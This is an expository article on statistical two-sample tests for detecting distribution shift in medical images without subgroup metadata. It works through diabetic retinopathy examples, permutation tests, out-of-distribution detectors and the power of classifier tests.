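# Detecting distribution shift from unlabelled images without subgroup metadata

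## Distribution shift, subgroups and the question a two-sample test asks

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. It is a particular worry in medical imaging, where a classifier's output can decide whether a patient sees a specialist. Manufacturers of medical devices have to keep checking their products after release, but a clinic seldom has fresh diagnoses to compare with the model's outputs, and often nobody has recorded what changed. One way around this is to use a two-sample test, which checks whether a set of old images and a set of new ones could have come from the same distribution.

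Suppose a classifier grades diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels from diabetes and a frequent cause of blindness. It assigns each photograph of the back of the eye one of five grades, from healthy to most severe. Its developers validated it on photographs from many hospitals. Most of the photographs were sharp, but some were less so. A screening clinic then uses the classifier mostly on photographs from cheaper, poorer cameras. This is an ordinary choice for a clinic. Table-top cameras take the best pictures, but, as *The Underutilized Ocular Fundus in Emergency Departments* points out, they cost more, take up more room and need a patient who can sit upright.

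Something close to this happened in north India in 2021. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) ran three commercial retinopathy algorithms on photographs of 250 people with diabetes, all taken with one model of low-cost camera. Specificity, the share of healthy eyes that an algorithm correctly clears, ranged from 14% to 96%. One algorithm reported retinopathy in 446 of 500 eyes, while the human grader found it in 133. Poor image quality is only one possible reason for the failures, since the study used only one camera. All three algorithms were given the same photographs, so the effect of a change of setting depends on the model as well as on the change.

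The task model is the deployed classifier, here the retinopathy grader. A distribution describes how often each kind of image occurs. The source distribution, P, is the distribution of images on which the developers trained and validated the task model, and the reference set is a sample from P. The target distribution, Q, is the distribution of images the model receives in deployment. Metadata are recorded attributes of an image or patient, such as sex, ethnicity, scanner or image quality. Stratification means dividing the data into subgroups, by recorded or discovered attributes, and tracking each one.

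### Four kinds of shift

We write x for an image and y for its correct label, and use p for probabilities in the source data and q for those in the target data. For example, p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the image, and p(x | y) is the probability of an image among patients who share a label.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of images while the relation between image and label stays the same, so q(x) ≠ p(x) but q(y | x) = p(y | x). It can occur when a hospital changes its X-ray equipment. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) created such shifts by changing the share of images from each of two scanners in a public collection of chest X-rays.

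The condition on labels is an idealisation. A poor enough camera blurs away the tiny lesions of early retinopathy, so a clean-looking photograph from it is weaker evidence of a healthy eye than one from a good camera, and q(y | x) also changes slightly. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, handle this by treating the patient's anatomy as a separate, unobserved variable, which lets them distinguish a change in the patients ("population shift") from a change in the scanner or protocol ("acquisition shift"). Roschewitz and colleagues count both as covariate shift, which is convenient for detection because either one alters the images.

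Prevalence shift, also known as label shift, is a change in how common each label is, while images within each label look the same: q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y). The differences can be extreme. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases were malignant at one institution, 27 of 103 at another and 447 of 449 in a third collection. (The patients' ages differed too, so this was not prevalence shift alone.)

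Prevalence shift preserves P(X | Y), not P(Y | X). Suppose a pattern of spots appears in 80% of diseased eyes and 10% of healthy ones in every population. Where one patient in ten has the disease, an eye with the pattern is diseased with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. Where half the patients have it, the probability is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. P(Y | X) has nearly doubled although P(X | Y) is unchanged. Roschewitz and colleagues write that prevalence shift preserves P(Y | X), which is a misprint for P(X | Y). Their method depends on the correct version, because it resamples the reference set to match the new mix of labels and checks whether the images then agree, which they would not if P(X | Y) had changed. Castro and colleagues give the correct condition, as do Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based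 Digital Health*.

Concept shift is a change in which label goes with a given image: q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x), while in the pure case q(x) = p(x). Moleta, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, found an example in eye images of premature babies. Experts in 2007 and again in 2016 classified the same 34 photographs as normal, "pre-plus" or "plus", in order of increasing severity. The average score was higher in 2016 for 30 of the 34. The two cohorts ranked the images almost identically by severity (a rank correlation of 0.94), so the change was mainly in the threshold for calling an eye diseased. Agreement between individual experts was poor in both years, and some of the rise may be due to who took part. Because the photographs were identical, no comparison of images could have detected the change.

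Subgroup shift is a change in the proportions of subgroups that were all present in the source data. If g stands for the subgroup, then p(x) = Σ p(g) p(x | g) and q(x) = Σ q(g) p(x | g), summing over the subgroups. Only the weights p(g) and q(g) differ. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tool validated on people of all ages but then used in clinics mostly on the elderly.

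The same formula applies to the retinopathy clinic. Suppose photographs from poor cameras make up 10% of the source data and 80% of the clinic's, and the model is right on 75% of these photographs and 95% of the others. Its overall accuracy then falls from 93% on the source data to 79% at the clinic, although its accuracy on each kind of photograph is unchanged.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated such a case with real retinal photographs. Their source set mixed images of excellent, good and adequate quality, about 40% of them adequate, and their target set held only adequate images. No single target image was unusual by the standards of the source set, so a subgroup shift like this shows up only in the collection as a whole. For contrast, they also built a target set from images too poor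 to interpret, a kind absent from the source set. Out-of-distribution detection is suited to that second set because it judges images one at a time for being unlike the source data.

These categories overlap. A prevalence shift is a subgroup shift in which the subgroups are the diagnoses, and a change in the mix of cameras is usually a covariate shift too. Real deployments also tend to combine several shifts. Castro and colleagues describe a prostate-cancer model trained on scans of young men from a high-resolution research scanner, then deployed in ordinary hospitals with weaker scanners and older patients. A test on images alone can detect a shift only if it alters p(x), so it cannot detect pure concept shift.

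### How a hypothesis test works

Two batches of photographs always differ, even when they come from the same clinic in the same week. A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding whether the difference is larger than chance would ordinarily produce.

The rule starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing has changed (P = Q). In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) consider a developer who has labelled source images and unlabelled target images. Without target labels, the hypothesis can only be about the distribution of the images, p(x) = q(x).

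The next step is to compute a test statistic, a single number calculated from the two samples that tends to be large when their distributions differ. A crude example is the difference in average brightness. Practical tests on images use richer statistics, such as how well a newly trained network distinguishes the two samples.

The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The tester picks a significance level, by convention 5%, before looking at the data. If the p-value is no higher than that level, the tester rejects the null hypothesis, which in monitoring counts as an alarm.

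Two rates describe how good such a rule is. The false alarm rate, or type I error rate, is how often the test raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and a valid test at the 5% level keeps it to 5% or less. The detection rate, or power, is how often the test raises an alarm when the distributions differ. In their retinal study, Koch and colleagues estimated the detection rate by drawing many pairs of samples, one from the source and one from the target, and counting how often the test raised an alarm. They estimated the false alarm rate the same way, but with both samples drawn from the source.

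*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that people often misread p-values, including people with advanced statistical training. One common error is to take the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. If a hospital runs 100 checks at a 5% threshold, 10 of them after a real shift, and its test detects 80% of real shifts, it should expect 8 true alarms and 4.5 false ones. More than a third of its alarms would then be false, even though all of them had p-values below 5%. Another error is to read a small p-value as a large effect. With enough images, a test can flag a difference in brightness too slight to change any diagnosis.

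A p-value above 5% means only that the samples did not provide enough evidence against P = Q. This can happen even when the shift is real, if the sample is small or the statistic is weak. Koch and colleagues, for example, built a target set of photographs from women only, where about 60% of the source photographs came from women, and trained a network to separate the two sets. With 1,000 training images and 500 test images, the test raised an alarm 4% of the time, about the rate expected if nothing had changed. With 30,000 training images, the same shift and still 500 test images, it raised an alarm 79% of the time. For this reason statisticians say that a test "fails to reject" the null hypothesis. Dolin and colleagues write "Accept H0" in their decision rule, but that result does not establish that the data are unchanged.

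### A permutation test by hand

To get a p-value, the tester needs to know the distribution of the test statistic when P = Q. There is rarely a formula for this distribution when the data are images, so a permutation test estimates it from the data.

Suppose a program gives each photograph a blur score between 0 and 1. Three source photographs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three target photographs from the new clinic score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. We want to know whether the target photographs are blurrier, so the statistic is the target mean minus the source mean, which is 0.80 − 0.23 = 0.57.

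If the two distributions are the same, the words "source" and "target" are arbitrary tags on six scores, and any three of the six were equally likely to carry the tag "target". There are 20 ways to choose three from six. The tester works out the statistic for each:

| Scores tagged "source" | Scores tagged "target" | Target mean minus source mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 (as observed) | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.57 |
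| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.23 |
| … 15 more … | | |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | −0.57 |

Only the observed labelling reaches 0.57, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If the tester would have been equally interested in sharper photographs, the last row also counts, because it is just as extreme in the other direction, and the p-value becomes 2/20.

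The p-value is exactly 0.05, which counts as an alarm under the rule "0.05 or less" but not under "less than 0.05", the rule Dolin and colleagues use. With three scores in each group, the p-value cannot be lower, however far apart the groups are, because the observed labelling is always one of the 20 possible labellings. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, for the same reason, no permutation p-value can be zero. Four photographs in each group would allow 70 relabellings and a p-value as low as 0.014.

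With hundreds of images there are too many relabellings to list, so the tester draws a random selection of them, perhaps 1,000. Dolin and colleagues take the p-value to be b/m, where m is the number of random relabellings and b is the number whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. This can be zero, so *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) gives the correction (b + 1)/(m + 1). If m is 1,000 and b is 0, the corrected p-value is 1/1,001. In the blur example m is 19 and b is 0, which gives 1/20 again.

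The argument doesn't assume normally distributed data, and it works with any statistic the tester fixes before seeing the data. It does need the tags to be interchangeable when the distribution hasn't changed. Several images of one patient break that condition, because they resemble one another and belong in the same sample. Roschewitz and colleagues, working with mammography exams of four images each, shuffled whole exams because shuffling single images would have inflated the false alarm rate.

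### What a clinic could watch

The blur test used only the photographs. A clinic with the retinopathy model could extend that approach by comparing its incoming images with the reference set as a whole, which requires no diagnoses or patient records. If someone records the camera or patient group for each photograph, the clinic could instead count the photographs in each subgroup and track the model's results within it. A third option is to monitor the task model through its predictions, which are available immediately and without labels, or its errors, which can be identified only after a clinician supplies the correct diagnosis. Dolin and colleagues use a separate hypothesis test for the model's performance, with a different null hypothesis, namely that performance has fallen by no more than a margin fixed in advance.

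## The case for testing the images alone

In several papers from 2022 to 2024, Koch and colleagues argue for comparing the images directly. A model performs better on some kinds of patient and image than on others, and the mix can change once the model is in use. Often nobody has recorded the attributes that matter, and sometimes nobody knows what they are. But a change in the mix also changes the distribution of the images, so a test of P = Q can detect it without records of those attributes.

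A validation result such as "93% accurate" is an average over one particular mix of patients and cameras, and people rely on it to judge whether a device is safe enough to use. When the mix changes, that average no longer describes the device's accuracy in the clinic. Koch and colleagues consider this reason enough for a manufacturer to investigate, whether accuracy has fallen or risen.

### How uneven the performance is

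The retinal photographs came from EyePACS, a company that collected them in California. There were 130,486 images of 31,805 patients from many hospitals. Koch and colleagues trained a retinopathy grader on 78,126 of them and measured how well it detected "referable" retinopathy, meaning moderate disease or worse, on 26,150 others. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased images it caught, was 0.66 overall, but it varied widely between ethnic groups:

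| Ethnic group | Test images | Sensitivity | Accuracy (referable or not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American | 18,251 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| White | 2,977 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| African descent | 1,979 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Asian | 1,273 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Indian | 1,212 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Native American | 261 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Multi-racial | 197 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The lowest figure, 0.50 for Native American patients, is uncertain. The published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that only about 45 of the 261 images showed referable disease and that the model detected 22 or 23 of them. With so few diseased images, sampling error alone means the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.65. The uncertainty is larger still because the dataset has about four images per patient, and images from the same patient resemble one another. The gap between White and Indian patients (0.54 against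 0.79) is more reliable because each figure is based on a few hundred diseased images.

Ethnicity may not be the cause of that gap. By the same arithmetic, about a third of the Indian patients' images showed referable disease, compared with about one in eleven of the White patients'. If the disease was also more advanced in one group, that alone could change the sensitivity. The choice of measure also matters. White patients tie for the highest accuracy in the table but have the second-lowest sensitivity, because most of their images were healthy and the model was good at recognising healthy eyes.

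Other attributes mattered as much. Sensitivity was 0.82 for patients with a further condition, such as cataract or glaucoma, and 0.58 for the rest, though specificity was slightly lower for those with a further condition. Accuracy across the five grades fell from 0.89 on excellent photographs to 0.84 on adequate ones, while sensitivity for referable disease hardly changed. Koch and colleagues say that this model is not fit for clinical use and that its sensitivity is low by the standards of the field. Its results show that performance can differ between subgroups, but they are poor estimates of how much it differs in a commercial product.

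An earlier preprint, *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023), adds evidence from a different kind of image. It used Camelyon17, a public collection of images of stained lymph-node tissue from five hospitals that prepare and stain their samples differently. The researchers trained a network to detect tumour cells in small patches of tissue, using data from all five hospitals. Test accuracy was 0.860 overall and ranged from 0.759 to 0.926 across hospitals.

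The hospital with the worst result supplied 30,964 test patches, the second-largest number, so a shortage of data does not explain that result. If a developer validated this model on the mix of hospitals and then deployed it only at that one, accuracy would fall by ten percentage points. The results are less certain than the patch counts make them look, because all the patches came from 50 slides and the test set used only some of those. Each hospital's result therefore depends on a few tissue samples.

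The weak hospital also differed between papers. In 2022 Koch and colleagues singled out hospital 3 because their classifier did worse on its images, but in the 2023 preprint accuracy on the hospital with that number was 0.925, almost the best of the five. If both papers number the hospitals the same way, the weakness depended on the model as much as on the hospital. A list of weak subgroups made for one version of a product may then be wrong for the next.

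An overall score can hide such gaps. In a demonstration with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Koch and colleagues partly covered half of the digits with rectangles. The classifier's accuracy was 0.952 overall, but 0.986 on intact digits and 0.919 on covered ones. Pathologists call this hidden stratification, and *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* warns that the differences can exceed 20%. It recommends collecting the metadata needed to evaluate each subset separately. Uneven performance therefore supports stratification as much as it supports testing the images, so the case for testing the images alone depends on what happens when the metadata are missing.

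### Changes that nobody wrote down

Koch and colleagues chose the EyePACS dataset because it is unusually well documented, but ethnicity was recorded for only 77% of the images. When the researchers required a diagnosis, adequate image quality, and the patient's sex and ethnicity, they lost about 30% of the full collection of 186,266 images. They expect image quality and co-morbidities to be recorded even less often in ordinary clinics. The problem extends beyond medicine. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) describes subgroup annotations in real datasets as rarely available or rarely detailed enough.

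Even complete records can lack the attribute associated with a model's failures. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined a mammography model's failures, accounting for the relationships among race, age and breast density. Missed abnormalities were not significantly associated with race or density, but they were more common where there was architectural distortion, a puckering of the breast tissue without an obvious lump. A monitor that tracked only demographics would have missed this feature.

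Equipment can be just as important. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) report in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* that a software upgrade on the mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women whom a commercial AI system recalled for further tests. A new decision threshold lowered the recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%. The patients need not have changed, and few people listing subgroups would think to include the machine's software version.

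Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found a similar pattern with Google's mammography system. They tested it on 115,973 women screened by Britain's National Health Service and found no notable gaps between the AI and the first human reader by age, deprivation, ethnicity or breast density. But the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner model from one manufacturer, compared with 6.3% on that manufacturer's older model.

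Kelly and colleagues then ran the system in the background at 12 sites in London in 2023, with thresholds set on images from 2016. It recalled 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, well above the target, and they reset the thresholds after about two weeks. This supports the claim that the mix changes in use, and that checking demographics can miss the change. It is weaker support for testing images, because they found the scanner effect in recorded metadata and the London shift in the system's recall rate, without needing to compare any images.

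Ink is a better example of something that records leave out. Dermatologists sometimes mark the skin before photographing a mole, and Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that medical metadata do not reveal such marks. To study them, the researchers had to label by hand the colour of artefacts in 11,355 images from three public datasets. A skin-lesion classifier trained without inked images lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on images with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink.

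### Why the images should carry a trace

A more general reason to look at the images is that they are the model's only input. If a(x) is the probability that the model's answer to image x is correct, its accuracy on the source data is Σ p(x) a(x), summed over all possible images. For a fixed model, a(x) depends only on p(y | x), the distribution of labels given the image. Any loss of accuracy therefore requires a change in p(x), the distribution of images, in p(y | x), or in both.

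This argument has one gap. Two groups of patients might have the same distribution of images, while a faint spot means disease more often in one group than in the other. If the proportions of these groups changed, p(y | x) would change but p(x) would not. The subgroup shift would then cause a concept shift that is undetectable from the images.

Most attributes probably leave some trace in the images. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, yet Koch and colleagues trained a network that detected a shift to women only, once it had enough images. In arguing for subgroup monitoring, *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* notes that deep-learning models can also extract a patient's race from medical images, though how they do so remains unclear. But a trace can be too faint to detect with the number of images a clinic has.

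### Why checking images one at a time does not work

Many developers already have out-of-distribution detectors, which need no metadata. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls this approach sample-level detection, as opposed to the window-level detection of a two-sample test.

Sample-level detection is a poor fit for subgroup shift because only the proportions of the groups change. If a clinic now receives only images from group g, each of those images was already present in the source data, at no less than p(g) times its new frequency. In the EyePACS data, photographs of adequate quality make up 40% of the source. If the target contains only adequate photographs, each can be at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as common as before, which does not make it an outlier.

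Koch and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Hidden in Plain Sight* with two experiments on handwritten digits. They used ODIN, a popular detector that slightly adjusts each image to sharpen the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, then scores it by how confident the classifier is in its prediction. In one experiment, the source data had no 5s and the target data were all 5s, so every target image came from a class the classifier was not trained on. In the other, the source data had all ten digits and the target data were again all 5s, an extreme subgroup shift in which 5s went from roughly one image in ten to every image.

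In both cases, the threshold was set so that ODIN accepted 95% of source images. ODIN flagged 80% of the 5s when the classifier was trained without 5s, but only 4% when 5s were part of the source. A detector that flagged 5% of all images at random would have caught about 5% of the 5s.

The paper also gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen source image gets a more "familiar" score than a randomly chosen target image. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5. ODIN's AUC was 0.96 for the unfamiliar 5s and 0.44 for the familiar ones, so the familiar 5s looked, if anything, slightly more typical than the average digit. The paper reports the same pattern with other detectors and other shifts.

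An AUC of 0.44 is useless for judging one image, but it is not quite chance. With 500 images from each collection, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.018, so 0.44 would be more than three standard errors below 0.5. A two-sample test comparing ODIN's scores across the two collections would probably have detected this shift.

Out-of-distribution detectors have trouble even with some images that really are new. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors on images with artefacts such as ink marks and colour charts. Most did worse when the artefact's colour differed from that of the region the classifier relies on. On reddish skin lesions, for example, one well-known detector was much better at spotting red ink than black. One likely reason is that many detectors discount the directions in which a network's features vary most, and differences in colour tend to lie along those directions.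 The colour difference lowered AUC by an average of 7.1 points for detectors that used features from inside the classifier, and by 1.5 points for those based mainly on its output. The study did not include two-sample tests, but one built on the same internal features might have the same weakness and miss the ink even when it tests the whole collection.

Image-by-image checks are still useful. One unreadable photograph among 500 good ones hardly changes the distribution, so a two-sample test would not catch it. Koch and colleagues describe out-of-distribution detection as a crucial part of any safety-critical system.

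### What it offers over stratification

The most obvious advantage is that clinics need not collect attributes such as patients' ethnicity or the quality of each photograph, and missing entries do not affect the test. This advantage is greater where records are worse. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that runs 17 of its own imaging algorithms, check recorded scanner settings and patient demographics every week. A hospital with records like these gains less from an image test. But even these records can have faults. When the label on a type of MRI scan changed at Mayo, scans stopped reaching one algorithm until staff noticed that its weekly count of runs had dropped to zero.

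With an image test, the manufacturer also does not have to guess which subgroups matter. This helps when the relevant groups are unknown, as the software upgrade and the architectural distortion suggest they often are. The advantage mostly disappears where earlier work has already identified the dangerous groups. One drawback is that an alarm does not show which group has grown. Koch and Baumgartner have since worked on this side of the problem too, and in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, written with Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, they stress the importance of monitoring performance at a granular level.

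Testing the images alone can also detect simulated changes in how images are made. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including changes in brightness, added noise, blur, rotation and combinations of alterations. For two public classifiers, they compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images at a time. A kernel test on the classifiers' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and the same kind of test on their outputs did so in 52%. The alterations were made in software and may be easier to detect than a real change of scanner. Badea and colleagues also stress that an alarm does not establish harm.

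A monitor that counts one attribute at a time can miss a change in how attributes are combined. Suppose the source set is half women and half men, with each sex photographed equally often on two cameras. At the new clinic, all the women are photographed on one camera and all the men on the other. Women still make up half the patients and each camera still takes half the photographs, so both counts look normal. A two-sample test on the images can in principle detect the change, but only if both sex and camera are detectable in the photographs, and sex leaves only a faint trace.

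Finally, one test of the images can replace separate tests for each subgroup. Crossing the seven ethnic groups in the EyePACS data with three levels of image quality, two sexes, and the presence or absence of co-morbidities gives 84 subgroups. The 261 Native American test images would be spread over 12 of them, about 22 images each, of which perhaps four would show referable disease. Running many tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. With twenty independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64% when nothing has changed. A stricter level for each test reduces that chance but makes real changes harder to detect.

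This advantage depends on the change being large enough to alter the collection as a whole, and for small groups it may not be. If a group grows from 2% of patients to 4%, at most 2% of the total probability moves, however distinctive the group's images are. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) found a related weakness in commonly used drift detectors. The paper added noise to one subgroup of a chosen size in artificial data, and the detectors caught the change only when the subgroup made up a large part of the data. The benchmark did not use images, but a small group's change is diluted in the same way in a collection of images. A single test on the whole collection is therefore least sensitive to changes in small groups, which are among those that subgroup monitoring is supposed to protect.

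### What it still needs

The manufacturer still needs images from the clinic. These can be unlabelled, but someone has to arrange technical access and protect the patients' data. Koch and colleagues think this is realistic for manufacturers, which have to monitor their devices anyway, but harder for an outside auditor without the relevant technical knowledge. Some tests also require training a network on images from both source and target, so a clinic must collect a set of images before the first check.

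The reference set has to represent the data on which the model was validated, because the test compares the clinic's images only with that set. The EyePACS reference set excluded every photograph too poor to interpret, and about 9% of the original collection fell short of adequate quality. A clinic would have to filter its own images in the same way. If it tested all its photographs, it could set off an alarm on the first day without any change in its patients or cameras.

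Koch and colleagues' tests used no metadata, but the researchers used recorded attributes to create all the shifts, which were in image quality, sex, ethnicity and co-morbidity. They had little choice, because they could measure a detection rate only if they knew that a shift had taken place. Their results therefore show that the tests can detect changes in recorded attributes. It is reasonable to infer that the tests also work for unrecorded attributes, since they never used the records, but the researchers did not test this directly.

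Most of the simulated shifts were also extreme, with a target set drawn entirely from one subgroup. In a real clinic, a subgroup's share is more likely to drift from, say, 40% to 55%. Koch and colleagues recommend that, before anyone uses the tests in live surveillance, researchers and a device manufacturer try them on historical shifts from a deployed system.

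## How the tests compare two sets of images

The blur test described earlier reduced each photograph to one number, compared the two averages and shuffled the tags to get a p-value. Tests on real images follow the same plan, but they usually get the numbers from a neural network, because nobody knows in advance whether to look for a change in blur, ethnicity or scanner. A classifier test trains a network to tell source images from target images. A kernel test compares how similar images are within each set and between the sets. An output test reuses the task model's predictions.

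### Why raw pixels are a poor basis for a test

A colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels, the size that Koch and colleagues used for retinal images, consists of 786,432 numbers. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) point out in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* that classical two-sample tests such as the t-test work well only on one number at a time. A tester could run such a test on every number, but would then have to allow for 786,432 chances of a false alarm. The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. At an overall level of 5%, each test would have a level of about 0.00000006.

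Testing each pixel separately can work when the images line up and the change always falls in the same place. Rabanser and colleagues compared the sixes in the official training and test sets of MNIST, whose images have only 784 pixels. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, because the training sixes lean slightly to the right. But retinal lesions can appear almost anywhere, so a rise in disease doesn't change any single pixel by much.

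Testing all the numbers together runs into noise instead. Suppose there are 100 source and 100 target images, each number in an image varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the shift raises just one of the numbers by 1. A tester who knew which number to look at would find a difference of about seven standard errors. A tester who didn't know might compute the squared distance between the two average images. The shift adds 1 to that distance. With d numbers per image, chance makes the distance vary with a standard deviation of √(8d)/100, which is 0.28 when d is 100, 2.8 when d is 10,000 and 25 when d is 786,432. The same shift is easy to detect in the smallest images and hopeless in the largest. (Neighbouring pixels are correlated, so a real photograph behaves as if it had fewer numbers than this.)

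Kernel tests have the same weakness, although many researchers believed otherwise. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, traced part of that belief to the design of earlier experiments. Some had shifted every number in the data by 1, so the total difference between the distributions grew with the dimension and made up for the extra noise. Reddi and colleagues kept the total difference constant, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how hard two distributions are to tell apart. The power of kernel tests fell as the dimension rose, at every kernel width they tried. Their evidence is simulations and calculations for a few simple distributions, which they describe as a first step towards a full theory.

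Natural images are also hard to compare because two photographs of the same thing can differ in nearly every pixel. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025) write that a pixel-based kernel does reasonably well on MNIST but would need huge samples to detect a change in what complex photographs show.

The usual remedy is an encoder, a network that turns an image into a short vector of features. Even an untrained encoder can help. In the simulated shifts of Rabanser and colleagues, a kernel test with 100 target images detected the shift 28% of the time on raw pixels and 43% of the time on 32 features from an encoder with random weights. But an encoder maps many different images to the same features, so no test on those features can detect a shift that changes the images but leaves the distribution of features the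 same, however many images there are. Rabanser and colleagues think such a shift is very unlikely unless someone designs it to evade the test. It is more likely when the encoder produces few features, as the output test illustrates.

### Training on one part and testing on the rest

Classifier tests and learned kernel tests share a procedure:

1. Split the source images into a training part and a held-out part, and do the same with the target images.
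2. Train the network on the two training parts, so that its features separate source from target as well as possible.
3. Fix the network and compute the test statistic on the held-out images.
4. Get a p-value from a known formula or by shuffling the tags of the held-out images.

The split keeps the false alarm rate under control even though a large network can memorise its training images. Suppose nothing has changed and a network trains on 500 images tagged "source" and 500 tagged "target". The tags are arbitrary, but the network may still memorise all 1,000 images and classify every one correctly. A test on the same images would then raise a false alarm every time. The network has not trained on the held-out images, so if P = Q, its scores on them are unrelated to their tags. The argument for shuffling tags therefore applies as it did to the blur scores, however good or bad the network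 is.

In principle, a tester could avoid the split by retraining the network after every shuffle. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) mentions this alternative, but 1,000 shuffles would mean training 1,000 networks.

The split has to keep related images together. If a patient has photographs in both the training and held-out parts, the network can learn to recognise that patient's eyes. All of the patient's photographs carry the same tag, so the network would beat chance on held-out images even with no shift. For a similar reason, Koch and colleagues kept all lymph-node images from the same tissue slide on one side of the split.

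Splitting the images also creates a trade-off, because more training images make a better network but leave fewer for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the same trade-off in the choice of network, since a flexible one can find subtler differences but needs more training images. Liu and colleagues' lower bound on the test's power is highest when the number of training images grows roughly as N to the power 3/4, where N is the total number of images. The share of images used for training should therefore shrink as N grows. This result assumes that training always finds the best possible network, and it does not give the exact split for a particular N.

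### The classifier test

The idea of the classifier test is that nobody can sort two piles of images that come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab label every source image 0 and every target image 1, shuffle and split them, and train a network to predict the label. The test statistic is the network's accuracy on the held-out images. If P = Q, each prediction is no better than a coin toss, so the number of correct answers among n held-out images follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. For large n, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5/√n, so that

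z = (accuracy − 0.5) / (0.5/√n)

is the number of standard deviations by which the network beats chance.

For example, if the network is 55% accurate on 1,000 held-out images, then z = 0.05/0.0158 = 3.16 and the p-value is below 0.001. The same accuracy on 100 images gives z = 0.05/0.05 = 1.0 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is too high to signal a shift at the 5% level because the smaller sample provides less evidence.

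Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the approximate power of the test. If the network's true accuracy is ½ + ε and the significance level is α, then

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − ½ Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. To reach 80% power, the expression in the outer brackets must equal 0.84. Solving for n gives roughly 1.54/ε², so halving the network's advantage over chance quadruples the number of images required.

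| True accuracy of the network | Held-out images for 80% power | Smallest rise in a subgroup's share that allows this accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 | 20 percentage points |
| 55% | about 620 | 10 percentage points |
| 52% | about 3,900 | 4 percentage points |
| 51% | about 15,500 | 2 percentage points |

These totals count source and target images together, half of each, and leave out the training images.

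The last column relates accuracy to the size of a subgroup shift. Suppose that photographs of merely adequate quality rise from 40% of the images to 55%, with nothing else changed. A network that recognised these photographs perfectly would do best by answering "target" for all of them and "source" for the rest. It would classify 55% of target images and 60% of source images correctly, or 57.5% overall. More training cannot raise this limit, because most target images look just like source images. At 57.5% accuracy, the test needs about 270 held-out images. When the subgroup is hard to recognise, accuracy is lower and the number of images needed rises steeply.

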